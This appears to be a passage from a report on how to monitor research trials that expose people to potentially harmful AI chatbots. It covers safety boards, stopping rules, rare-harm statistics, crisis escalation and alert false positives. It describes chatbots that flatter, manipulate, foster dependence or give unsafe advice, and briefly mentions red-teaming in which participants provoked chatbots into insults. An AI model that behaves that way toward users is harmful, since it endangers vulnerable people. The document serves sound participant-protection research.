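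Kirk and colleagues report results for the month-long group only up to the final session, so their results don't show how long the sadness lasted. Researchers could message participants a few weeks later to ask how they are and whether they have started using another companion, which would show who still needs help.

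## Independent safety boards and rules for stopping a trial

A participant in a month-long chatbot trial could get much worse in the second week, and checking on them after the trial ends would be too late. Someone has to review evidence of harm while people are still using the chatbot. The researchers are badly placed to do this because they want to finish the trial and because early results could influence how they run it. Medical trials often give the job to a data safety monitoring board (DSMB), a group of independent experts who review the data as it comes in and can recommend changing or stopping the trial.

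### Who sits on the board and what it sees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, set out its policy on safety boards in 1998. A board should include, or be able to consult, statisticians, ethicists, trial experts and clinicians who know the condition under study. Ideally, nobody who reviews the results has any connection with the trial, and people with a financial stake in the outcome must stay out of discussions of confidential data. In a chatbot trial, that would exclude employees of the company that makes the chatbot from those discussions.

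A chatbot trial also needs a board member who understands the software. A psychiatrist can recognize worsening depression but may not think to check whether the chatbot behaves differently after 50 messages than after five. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* (Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone, 2024) mentions a similar proposal for digital trials in general.

The board sees results that the researchers don't. *When enough is enough* (Todd, Heyderman and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked in FEAST, a trial of rapid intravenous fluids for critically ill African children. Before each meeting, the trial's statistics center wrote two reports. The open report combined the results of all the arms, and the trial's managers received it too. The closed report listed deaths and other outcomes for each arm, and only the board saw it.

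If researchers learn halfway through a trial that users of the flattering chatbot are getting lonelier, they might watch those participants more closely, try harder to get their surveys back, or end the trial when the result looks most striking. Any of these would distort the comparison between groups. Researchers can avoid this problem by seeing only totals for all groups combined, but those totals can hide a danger. If 12 participants report thoughts of self-harm, the total doesn't show whether 11 of them used the same version of the chatbot.

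Keeping researchers unaware of who is in which arm is difficult in a chatbot trial, because anyone who reads a few transcripts can tell a flattering chatbot from a neutral one. The people who read transcripts for safety should therefore not analyze the results.

A charter written before the trial starts sets out how the board works and what it may recommend. The FEAST board could recommend stopping the whole trial, dropping an arm or ending recruitment in a subgroup, and it could comment on changes to the trial's written plan. In a chatbot trial that tests five levels of friendliness, a board with the same powers could recommend dropping the most harmful level and continuing the other four.

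An institutional review board (IRB) judges the plan before anyone takes part, and its yearly review may come long after a four-week trial has finished. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) reviews data from each arm during the trial but, unlike an IRB, usually only makes recommendations. NIH treats the two as separate safeguards and wants the IRB to receive regular reports of what the monitoring finds. Helping a participant in immediate danger is a job for trained staff, since neither board is set up to do it.

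### When a funder requires a board

US federal regulations require a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) only for emergency research done without consent, as the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences notes in its policy. NIH also requires a monitoring plan for every trial it funds or conducts, and a DSMB for any of these trials that has several sites and an intervention that could put participants at risk. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, describes the DSMB requirement more broadly, as also covering high-risk interventions and highly vulnerable participants.

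The 2015 policy of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) has three levels of monitoring. For a minimal-risk trial at a single site, the lead researcher and the institutional review board may be enough. The next level adds one independent expert, whom NIMH recommends for blinded trials. This person may work at the same institution as the researchers but can't be their collaborator, supervisor or subordinate. The highest level is a full data and safety monitoring board, which NIMH requires for all multi-site trials and some single-site ones.

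Counting sites made sense when hospitals recruited the patients, because trials with several sites were usually large. An online trial can recruit thousands of people across a country from one office and still count as single-site. NIH's rules also don't cover a trial paid for entirely by an AI company or a foreign government. The safety measures listed earlier for the six chatbot trials don't include a DSMB, although a team may have described one in an appendix.

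Short behavioral studies usually have no data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) because their risks are low and a session such as a 20-minute chat ends before a board could meet. The National Cancer Institute once required a DSMB for every late-stage randomized trial, but dropped that blanket rule for low-risk behavioral and nutritional trials while still asking for a monitoring plan. Researchers running a short study can get some of the same protection by testing the first 100 people and checking them for distress before recruiting the rest.

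For a month-long trial of a manipulative chatbot, neither reason applies. But a board that meets every three months, as is usual, might first meet after the trial had ended. One solution is to have a small group finish the four weeks first, and have the board review their results before anyone else begins. After that, the board could get a short report every week.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

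If a chatbot has no effect on anyone, a single test at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 still has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one. That chance rises if researchers test the data several times and stop at the first significant result. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulated false-alarm rates above 8 percent with two looks at the data and above 11 percent with four.

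Early results are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which the true success rate was 30 percent in both arms. When each arm had 143 people, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a statistically significant gap of 11 percentage points (*p* = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 people, but because there were many more participants, it was only 4.5 points and no longer significant.

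Something similar happened in FEAST. In the first report, which covered 406 children, the death rate was 30 percent lower among those given rapid fluids, but in the fifth, which covered 2,987, it was 46 percent higher. If the board had trusted the first report, it would have favored the more dangerous treatment.

To control false alarms, statisticians set stopping boundaries, which demand stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. They are easiest to compare as z-scores. A z-score is the difference between two arms divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to the usual *p* = 0.05, and a z-score of 3 to *p* = 0.0027. For a trial with five evenly spaced looks, the three best-known boundaries are:

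| Boundary | z-score needed at looks 1 to 4 | z-score needed at the final look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.41 each time | 2.41 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 | 2.04 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 3.29 each time | 1.96 |

If the second look gives a z-score of 2.5, the board would consider stopping under Pocock's boundary but would continue under O'Brien-Fleming or Haybittle-Peto. Pocock's boundary is easier to cross early but harder to cross at the final analysis, so a trial that ends with a z-score of 2.2 has a significant result under the other two but not under Pocock.

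O'Brien-Fleming suits trials in which early results are likely to be unstable, because it makes stopping very hard at first and gradually easier. Haybittle-Peto is the simplest to explain, and its early looks at the data barely affect the final test. Some trials that use it set the z-score threshold for early looks at 3 instead of 3.29. Alpha spending recalculates the thresholds according to how much of the planned data has come in, which gives researchers more freedom over when to look. This helps in online trials, which often recruit faster or slower than planned.

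Ciolino and colleagues advise boards to treat all these boundaries as guides and weigh them with everything else they know about the trial. Three suicide attempts in one arm and none in the other wouldn't cross any boundary in the table, but a board would be right to ask what the chatbot said to those three people.

### Why harm may need less evidence than benefit

Stopping a trial early because a treatment works encourages doctors everywhere to use it, so the evidence has to convince people who had no part in the trial. To stop a trial because of harm, a board needs only enough evidence to conclude that participants shouldn't face the risk any longer. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* likewise says that stopping for harm should require less evidence than stopping for benefit, because patient safety comes first.

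Some trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit at early interim analyses. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of hydroxychloroquine and other drugs planned three interim analyses. To stop for benefit, the z-score had to reach 4.33 at the first, 2.96 at the second and 2.36 at the third. The threshold for serious adverse events was about 2.37 at all three. According to the protocol, proving definitive harm was not the trial's focus.

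Before the FEAST trial, its safety board agreed to stop for benefit if *p* fell below 0.002, and it discussed possible harm without setting a threshold. It later decided that stopping for harm should require less evidence, but didn't say how much less. In January 2011, 10.2 percent of the children in each rapid-fluid arm had died within 48 hours, compared with 7.0 percent of those on standard care. The main comparison had a *p*-value of 0.01, and combining the two fluid arms gave 0.004. Neither value was below the 0.002 threshold for benefit, but the board unanimously recommended stopping.

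That was surely the right decision, since the fluids had no realistic prospect of turning out to be better. But because the board never fixed a threshold for harm, nobody can say whether it would also have stopped at 0.03, or how often that approach would produce false alarms. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) report in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that trial protocols often leave stopping guidelines vague or omit them.

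Unlike most drug trials, a harmful-exposure trial mainly aims to find out whether the chatbot causes harm, so the evidence that could justify stopping it is also the result the researchers are looking for. If the board stops the trial at the first weak sign of harm, the trial may overestimate the effect and fail to convince skeptics, and another team may then expose more people to settle the question. But waiting for overwhelming evidence means participants suffer so that the estimate can be more precise.

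The best approach is to use different stopping rules for different harms. Participants can reasonably agree to risk a small, temporary effect, such as feeling slightly less satisfied with their friends, so for that outcome the board could use a Haybittle-Peto boundary and stop early only if the result is already clear. For outcomes as serious as severe depression, a Pocock boundary with a low threshold for stopping makes more sense, even though it will sometimes stop a trial of a harmless chatbot.

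A board may also stop a trial for futility, which means the trial is unlikely to answer its question. One method uses the data so far to estimate the chance of a significant final result, and trials typically consider stopping if that chance falls below 10 or 20 percent. Stopping this way doesn't increase false alarms, but it raises the risk of missing a real effect. Harmful-exposure trials have an ethical reason to use such a rule, because people would otherwise keep using a suspect chatbot for no useful purpose. The board should still be careful about what it concludes, because a trial that can no longer show an effect on loneliness may also be far too small to rule out an effect on suicide attempts.

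### Two trials with boards

The ARTEMIS trial tests a campaign against stigma together with software that helps local health workers treat depression and suicide risk among adolescents in 60 slum areas of New Delhi and Vijayawada, India. The protocol, *An intervention to reduce stigma and improve management of depression* (Yatirajula, Kallakuri and colleagues, 2022), plans for about 1,980 high-risk participants. The trial's safety board meets every three months, and its chair gets a monthly report of serious adverse events.

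The board looks for harm in the answers to a question about suicidal thoughts, scored from 0 to 3. It treats the intervention as probably harmful if the share of participants scoring above 2 is higher in the intervention arm, with a z-score of at least 3. As written, the rule counts only people who choose the most severe answer, "nearly every day". The rule is not binding, and the board must also use its clinical judgment. If the intervention appears to help, the trial continues, because the researchers want to know whether the benefit lasts.

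A threshold of three standard deviations is hard to meet in this trial. Adolescents in the same slum tend to resemble each other, so 990 of them provide less information than 990 unrelated people. Under the protocol's assumption about how similar they are on its main outcome, each arm provides only as much information as about 236 independent participants. If 10 percent of the comparison arm reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day, about 20 percent of the other arm would have to report them to meet the threshold.

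That rule may be acceptable for a program that everyone expects to help, since a false alarm could deprive vulnerable adolescents of support, but it would be a poor one for a chatbot that researchers expect to do harm.

The second trial is closer to a chatbot study. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of trials of Wysa, a mental health app with an AI chatbot, in a version for people with chronic pain. Participants are aged 45 or older and have symptoms of depression or anxiety. Everyone gets the chatbot, and the trials test whether well-timed notifications encourage people to use it. The study recruits throughout the United States but counts as single-site.

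Its board has three members, with expertise in mental health, chronic pain, behavioral interventions and statistics. They are independent of the researchers and the funder. They met before the first participant joined and will meet again before each new trial in the series, or sooner if a safety concern arises. The researchers must tell the board within five business days about any serious event that the app may have caused. Both the board and the IRB must approve major changes to the protocol.

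The Wysa researchers won't analyze outcomes during the trial. The board will consider stopping early only if it finds that the app is contributing to serious adverse events and that the risks of continuing outweigh the benefits. This is reasonable when both arms get the same therapeutic content and differ only in their notifications. But in a trial of a flattering or manipulative chatbot, a board under the same rules could discuss a hospital admission and might never learn that one whole arm was gradually becoming more depressed.

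It would also depend heavily on judging the cause of individual events, which is often impossible. If a participant attempts suicide after a divorce and three weeks with a flattering chatbot, no expert can reliably say how much the chatbot contributed. Hall and colleagues therefore support comparing adverse events statistically between arms.

### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

Comparing trial arms works poorly when the harm is rare, as OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT illustrate. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is also 0.15 percent for signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 percent for signs of possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI's system flagged these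 conversations, and OpenAI warns that some are false positives. Nobody confirmed a diagnosis or checked whether the person later came to harm.

Imagine a trial with two arms of 1,000 people that lasts four weeks, and suppose 0.15 percent of participants show a warning sign each week. The comparison arm should then have 1,000 × 4 × 0.0015 = 6 cases. If the other chatbot doubles the rate, its arm should have 12. For rare events, the standard error of the difference is about the square root of the total number of cases, so

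*z* = (12 − 6) / √(12 + 6) ≈ 1.4

That is well below 3, and below the 1.96 needed for significance in a single ordinary test. If a chatbot doubled the rate of suicidal warning signs, the result would have only about a one in 20 chance of crossing a threshold of 3.

With 4,500 people per arm, the expected numbers would be 27 and 54, which gives a z-score of exactly 3. The result would still fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of crossing it, the trial would need about 7,400 people per arm. None of the chatbot trials described earlier was close to that size.

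These calculations assume that:

- participants show warning signs as often as ChatGPT users do, although they may use the chatbot less and talk about different things;
- each week's cases are new people;
- nobody drops out, and the board tests the data only once;
- the system detects warning signs equally well in both arms.

If the same people showed warning signs every week, the trial would need about 18,000 people per arm instead of 4,500. False positives also make harm harder to detect. If half of the six cases in the comparison arm were false positives and the chatbot doubled only the real cases, the expected counts would be 6 in the comparison arm and 9 in the chatbot arm, with a z-score of about 0.8.

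The assumption that flagged conversations measure harm equally well in every arm is especially doubtful for a companion chatbot. People may confide more in a friendlier chatbot, so it could produce more flagged conversations than a colder one without making anyone more suicidal. The board should therefore also see how participants in every arm answer the same survey questions.

If none of the *n* participants in a trial has an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This is called the rule of three, and it works because, at a rate of 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no events is about 5 percent. After a trial with no suicide attempts among 1,000 users of a chatbot, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 333. The earlier figure of 1 in 270, for 800 people using relationship-seeking chatbots, comes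 from the same rule.

### Watching for commoner signs

Since a board can't count on detecting rare harms, it should also watch for more common problems that may precede them, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, lost sleep and withdrawal from friends. Suppose 10 percent of people in the comparison arm and 15 percent in the other arm start sleeping badly. With 1,000 people per arm, the expected z-score is about 3.4. The board would probably detect this increase, even though it is much smaller in relative terms than the one in the previous example, because the problem is common.

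*A pragmatic randomized control trial and realist evaluation* (Hensel, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of Big White Wall, an online mental health service with peer support. The trial's adverse events included worsening depression or anxiety and declining social integration, along with hospital admissions and deaths. A three-member board was to review the available data after 150 participants had completed three months, and again after 500 had.

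Any increase in a depression or anxiety score counted as worsening, which is a very broad definition. Scores rise and fall for many reasons, as they did even for the hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, so a board can learn from these cases only by comparing the trial arms.

Monitoring many signs raises the risk of a false alarm, just as checking the data many times does. With ten unrelated signs and a threshold of 0.05 for each, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will cross it by luck. A threshold of three standard deviations for each would reduce that to about 3 percent, but it is better to choose two or three signs in advance and use a less strict threshold for those. No one has yet proved that lost sleep or dependence on a chatbot leads to more serious harm, so a board should investigate an increase in either, and pause the trial if the increase is large.

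Boards of online trials can also miss serious events. *Reducing suicidal thoughts in the Australian general population through web-based self-help* (van Spijker, Calear and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial for adults with suicidal thoughts. A board of two psychiatrists and a suicide researcher would get monthly figures on self-reported suicide attempts and contacts with a crisis line. But participants could remain anonymous, so the researchers would have no way of finding out whether anyone had died by suicide.

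When someone stops answering in a chatbot trial that recruits from an anonymous panel, the researchers usually don't know whether that person has lost interest or is in hospital. The board should see how many people have dropped out of each arm and why, and the team should ask participants in advance for a way to reach them.

### How rarely trials report harm

A board could more easily recognize an unusual number of adverse events if earlier trials had published theirs. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 23 completed trials. Sixteen mentioned adverse events somewhere in their published documents, but only six reported any in their main results paper. Seven others stated there were none, and two said that adverse events were "not applicable".

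Some trials that reported no adverse events listed reasons for dropout that other trials would have counted as adverse events, and a few of these were serious. Researchers seemed to pay more attention to harm when the trial involved human contact. Of the trials in which a person supported the participants, 82 percent included a statement about adverse events, compared with half of those with remote support or none. A fully automated chatbot trial resembles the trials with remote support or none.

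Reporting does not seem much better in studies of young people. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, examined 37 studies published between 2019 and 2024. Only 12 described how researchers assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. A randomized trial of XiaoE, a therapy chatbot for young adults with depression, did neither.

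Missing reports of adverse events can make research look safer than it is. An IRB that finds none in the literature may classify the next study as minimal risk, and the next team may then see no need for a safety board. All these studies tested products meant to help people. Researchers who set out to test a harmful chatbot have more reason to ask about adverse events in every arm and to publish the numbers, even when they are zero.

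### When the chatbot changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can change during a trial, because the company can update it at any time. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable answers from 77 to 91 percent on the company's own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50 to 97 percent on a test of emotional reliance. In a trial using that model, people who joined after the update would have talked to a substantially different chatbot.

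If every arm switches to a new model at the same moment, the comparison between arms is still fair. In the Wysa trials, for example, the comparison arm lets researchers account for app changes unrelated to the notifications. But after a model switch, the final result averages the effects of the old and new models. The new model may also respond differently to an instruction to flatter people, so the harmful exposure could become milder or stronger without the researchers noticing.

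Researchers can prevent the model from changing during a trial by using a fixed version, such as an open model run on their own computers. However, an update may correct a dangerous fault, such as bad answers to suicidal users. If researchers kept the old version after learning of the fault, they would be knowingly exposing people to it. They should instead pause the trial, apply the correction in every arm, test the chatbot again, and ask the board and the IRB to approve the change. They should also record which version each participant used, so that the board can review the periods before and after the update separately.

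Researchers can put a safety board in an awkward position by proposing changes to a trial. In July 2010, the managers of the FEAST trial asked to double the amount of fluid that children received in the first hour. They hadn't seen the results by arm, but the board knew that 10.1 percent of children in both fluid arms had died, compared with 7.7 percent in the other arm. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The board replied that it had "no issues with the amendments", because an objection might have revealed the results. Some investigators took this reply as a sign that the fluids were working.

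The same thing could happen if a chatbot team asked to make its companion friendlier because participants seemed unaffected. To prevent misunderstandings, the charter could require the board to vote on every increase in exposure and to answer only yes or no. A refusal would still give the researchers a hint about the results, but that is less harmful than increasing exposure to something that already appears to be hurting people.

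After any such change, earlier safety data counts for less. If 400 people use the new version and none is seriously harmed, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 0.75 percent for the rate of serious harm, however many people used the old version safely.

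## What to do when a participant is in danger

A safety board may notice after a week that one version of a chatbot is producing too many crises. It can't help a man who tells the chatbot on a Saturday night that he has been saving up pills. For that, a trial needs an escalation protocol, which sets out in writing who acts, how and how fast when a participant shows signs of danger. It should cover six steps:

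1. **Detect the warning sign.** Software scans the conversations, a questionnaire asks about suicidal thoughts, or the participant asks for help.
2. **Have a person review it.** A clinician reads the messages around the flagged one and judges how serious the danger is.
3. **Contact the participant within a fixed time.** The greater the danger, the shorter the time.
4. **Find lasting help.** The team refers the participant to a doctor or crisis service, or calls an ambulance if life is at risk.
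5. **Decide whether the participant should stop using the chatbot.**
6. **Report the event to the IRB,** which can then require changes to the trial.

Each step needs a named person and a backup to cover nights and weekends. Otherwise, the man's message may go unread until Monday even if the software flags it within seconds.

### The Daejeon voice coach

*Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* (Back, Choi and Youn, 2026) is an unusually detailed protocol for a trial at Daejeon University in South Korea. The researchers are randomly assigning 86 elite athletes to four weeks with either an AI voice coach or a wordless relaxation recording. This is not a harmful-exposure trial, since they hope the AI will reduce anxiety before competitions. But athletes often hide distress from their human coaches for fear of damaging their careers,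 and they may reveal it to an app.

Software checks the transcript of every coaching session. It looks for meaning instead of exact words, because Korean speakers often express suicidal distress indirectly. It then assigns any warning sign to one of three levels:

| Level | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The app gives a supportive reply and shows where to get help; the lead researcher reviews the case | One working day |
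| 2 | The app stops adapting its content to the athlete; the study psychiatrist makes contact | Same day |
| 3 | The team alerts the athlete's chosen emergency contact, and emergency services if the psychiatrist thinks it necessary | Immediately |

The psychiatrist also rules on every level 2 and level 3 alert. The same steps begin if an athlete reports thoughts of death or self-harm on a standard depression questionnaire, and the athlete must see crisis line numbers before continuing. The questionnaire matters because athletes in the comparison arm only listen to a recording, so they have no transcripts to check.

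The time limit for level 1 is a weak point. Sessions are on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, so a level 1 alert on Friday evening could wait until Monday. This delay is acceptable only if the software rarely classifies a level 3 emergency as level 1.

Before enrolling anyone, Back and colleagues test the software on statements it has not seen, including death metaphors that Koreans use for emphasis. It must catch at least 95 percent of level 3 statements and 90 percent of level 2 and level 3 statements combined. The test needs only 100 statements at those two levels. If the software caught exactly 90 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 83 to 94 percent, so software that passes could still miss about one dangerous statement in six.

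The researchers expect the software to miss some statements, so a clinician reads a random 10 percent of sessions, plus every session from the week before a level 2 or 3 alert, an adverse event or a withdrawal for psychological reasons. This audit can show that the software is failing, but it may come too late to help an athlete whose statement the software missed.

Any of these events suspends the whole trial:

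- two or more level 3 alerts;
- a suicide attempt or a death by suicide;
- a psychiatric hospital admission, or another serious adverse event, that the psychiatrist considers at least possibly related to the trial;
- a level 3 statement that the software missed.

The lead researcher must stop enrollment and all sessions the same day, tell the IRB within 24 hours, and send it a full report within five working days. Athletes already in the trial keep answering questionnaires, but sessions resume only if the IRB agrees.

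Unlike statistical stopping boundaries, these rules respond to single events, which suits a trial with 86 people. As written, though, the first rule counts alerts whether or not the psychiatrist confirms them, so false alarms alone could suspend the trial. The 43 athletes with the AI coach have 516 scheduled sessions between them. If one session in 500 set off a false level 3 alert, the chance of such a suspension would be more than one in four. Back and colleagues set no limit on false alarms because they expect each one only to trigger a supportive message and take up a clinician's time. At level 3, a false alarm could also frighten an athlete's family.

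The researchers explain that the trial has no data and safety monitoring board because it is small, noninvasive, run from a single center and only four weeks long, with no interim analysis of whether the coach works. They leave oversight to the IRB and the psychiatrist, who also reviews the accumulated safety data with the lead researcher at least once during enrollment and again at the end. That is reasonable for an app that teaches breathing exercises, but a large trial of a manipulative chatbot would need an independent board.

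### Reading every message or waiting for a report

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 100 people used Therabot, so staff stepped in roughly once for every four users.

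In the Therabot trial, the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Users sent an average of 260 each, or about 26,000 in total. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people used Therabot more at difficult times such as the middle of the night, when a lone monitor is likely to be asleep. Therabot therefore also showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line when it detected high-risk content.

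Kirk and colleagues gave participants in their month-long trial a "Report Harm" button, which ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants rated more than 37,000 conversations but pressed the button only for technical problems. The lack of harm reports is weak evidence of safety. If participants had shown signs of suicidal planning as often as ChatGPT users do, there would have been about 12 cases over the month. The true number may have been lower, since half the participants discussed government policy. But a button works only if people recognize that the conversation is harming them, and someone being flattered into a bad decision by a chatbot probably feels supported.

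Watching people directly can reveal distress that they don't report. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior. The participants spent 45 minutes provoking chatbots into insulting people from such universities, a form of red-teaming (attacking an AI system to find its faults). The researchers had excluded seven applicants with symptoms of trauma. Staff trained in counseling psychology watched by video and could end the session, and free counseling was available for a week afterwards.

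Distress rose by about one standard deviation, and five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the insults instead of contesting them. Software that looks for suicidal statements would have missed this reaction. But live observation takes a lot of staff time in a large trial. If 2,000 people each chatted for ten minutes a day, watching them all would take more than 330 hours a day.

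Patterns of use can also be a sign of danger. *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the SWIM trial of a weight-management app for 204 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Someone who weighs themselves more than three times a day, or who suddenly stops logging meals after using the app heavily, gets an immediate welfare check. But the safety officer reviews these data only once a month, so the check could come weeks after the change. Staff on a chatbot trial could check every day for conversations that last most of the night or for a heavy user who suddenly stops using the chatbot.

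In the SWIM trial, participants must stop using the app if their psychiatric symptoms worsen by more than 20 percent, if they develop disordered eating, or if they develop delusions about technology. The rule about delusions would be useful in a companion trial, but a clinician should apply it, to distinguish delusions from debatable opinions such as the view that AI may be conscious. A participant who thinks the chatbot is sending them secret instructions through the television needs urgent help.

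### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not in danger, because so few people are. Suppose a trial has 2,000 participants and 0.15 percent of them show signs of suicidal planning each week, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users. That is three people a week. If the detector catches 95 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, the expected weekly numbers are:

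- real alerts: 3 × 0.95 = 2.85
- false alerts: 1,997 × 0.01 ≈ 20

The team would get about 23 alerts a week, about three of which would be real. Over four weeks, the detector would have about a 45 percent chance of missing at least one real case.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, more than half of the alerts would be real, but at 5 percent only one in 36 would be. The effect also depends on whether the rate applies to people or to messages. Therabot's users sent about 65 messages a week. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, with each error independent of the others, would flag nearly half of such users each week.

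Real trials suggest that 1 percent of people a week is optimistic. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested two versions of the mental health chatbot Woebot on 160 adults for two weeks. They excluded anyone with suicidal plans or a suicide attempt in the past year, but their software still flagged about a fifth of participants for language suggesting they intended to harm themselves or others. No serious adverse events occurred. At that rate of flagging, a trial of 2,000 people would produce roughly 200 alerts a week, although people using a mental health app probably mention self-harm more often than most.

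*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports another pilot, in which 8 percent of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found none serious enough for a phone call. Some of the alerts may still have been correct, because someone can be in distress without being in immediate danger.

A human reviewer makes the false alarms manageable. If a clinician recognized 95 percent of the real cases and dismissed 90 percent of the false ones, the 23 weekly alerts would lead to about five phone calls, and more than half of those calls would be justified. At 15 minutes per alert, the review would take under six hours a week, though someone would have to be on call at all times.

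The detector should therefore be sensitive, but it should never call the police or an ambulance by itself. If the police visit a participant who was joking that a deadline would kill them, that participant may never confide in anyone on the study again.

### Participants whom nobody can locate

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform where researchers usually know participants only by an ID number. They can message these participants but can't phone them or tell an ambulance where to go. The Daejeon team can respond much more easily because it checks each athlete's registration, keeps their contact details and has someone to call in an emergency.

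In a month-long trial of a chatbot suspected of harm, researchers should ask participants for a phone number, an address and an emergency contact. To protect privacy, an independent clinical service could hold these details and look at them only after a clinician confirms an alert. Participants should also say whom the team must not call. A woman who has told the chatbot that she is afraid of her husband could be in more danger if the team phoned him, and an athlete may not want a coach to know.

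Some people will refuse to give the details needed to find them in an emergency, including people who joined because the study was anonymous. Losing them makes the sample less representative, and they may be the people the researchers most want to understand. Researchers can still offer them a short chat on a minor topic, with crisis numbers for the country they live in, but shouldn't give them a month with a manipulative chatbot.

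### How much the team should read

Monitoring protects participants only if software or people read what they confide. The Daejeon team limits the intrusion by deleting the voice recordings within 24 hours and keeping only the transcripts and other derived data. A trial could go further and let staff open a transcript only after an alert, but then nobody would find cases the software missed. A random audit like Daejeon's is a sensible compromise.

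The consent form should say who may read the conversations, how soon, and when the team would tell somebody else. Some participants will hold back if they know this, which makes their conversations less natural and their distress harder to detect. Secret monitoring would be worse, because people can't consent to a loss of privacy they don't know about. Participants also need to know the limits of the monitoring. The Daejeon researchers tell athletes that the app is not a crisis service and that no clinician is watching in real time, so nobody should ask for help there and wait for an answer.

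### When to interrupt the chatbot

A team that sees a dangerous conversation has to decide whether to stop it. Choi, Yoo and colleagues faced this choice in *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of 26 women with eating disorders. Each woman used two chatbots, for ten days each. One chatbot spoke as if it had recovered from an eating disorder, though the women knew its story was simulated.

Two of the researchers checked the conversations every day and were ready to step in if a chatbot encouraged self-harm or wrote anything life-threatening, which never happened. They waited until interviews afterwards to explain other problems, such as misinformation, because they wanted to see how people dealt with them in realistic use. A false claim made on the first day could therefore stand for ten days or longer.

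That delay is defensible when the mistake is harmless. The researchers had warned participants that the chatbots could respond unexpectedly and had instructed the chatbot with the recovery story not to give meal plans or weight-loss advice. But these participants were seriously ill. Their average score on a standard eating-disorder questionnaire was 4.3, slightly above the 4.0 average for people with a diagnosis, and four of them had anorexia. If a chatbot tells a woman with anorexia that fasting for two days is safe, the misinformation may be as dangerous as encouragement to self-harm.

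A better rule would be for the team to correct a reply at once, whatever type of error it contains, if a participant could be seriously hurt by acting on it before the next planned correction. Other errors can wait for the interview. The Therabot team was stricter and corrected inappropriate medical advice during the trial, though its aim was to treat people, not to observe how they coped with errors.

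Researchers in a harmful-exposure trial can't interrupt every harmful reply, because those replies are what they are testing, so they need to list beforehand the kinds they will interrupt. In a flattery trial, the chatbot might be allowed to tell a man that he was right to be angry with his brother, but not that he was right to stop taking his medication. Reviewers should be able to apply the list without asking the lead researcher, who has an interest in continuing the exposure.

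Signs of suicidal thinking should always end the exposure. In the Woebot trial, messages that the software flagged never reached the language model, and participants were offered helplines instead. A chatbot instructed to agree with everything should never answer a suicidal person. Turning off its friendliness could also do harm, because the person might feel rejected by the sudden coldness. It is safer to switch to a warm message that clinicians wrote in advance, and to have a human take over as soon as possible.

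### Whether rescue hides the harm

If the team helps everyone who gets into danger, the trial may make a chatbot look safer than it would be without supervision. Suppose 10 in 1,000 users of a friendly companion chatbot and 5 in 1,000 users of a colder one would attempt suicide without help. If monitoring prevented 80 percent of the attempts in both groups, the rates would fall to 2 and 1 in 1,000. The friendly chatbot would still double the risk, but the difference would shrink from 5 attempts per 1,000 users to 1, which is far too small for most trials to detect.

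The distortion is worse if monitoring works better in one arm, as it may if people confide more in the friendly chatbot. If the team prevented 90 percent of the attempts in that arm and 60 percent in the other, there would be 1 attempt with the friendly chatbot and 2 with the colder one, so the more dangerous product would appear safer.

This is no reason to withhold help. Researchers can instead count each crisis as an outcome, recording it when a clinician confirms it and before any help has had an effect. They can also check the count against the survey answers from each arm.

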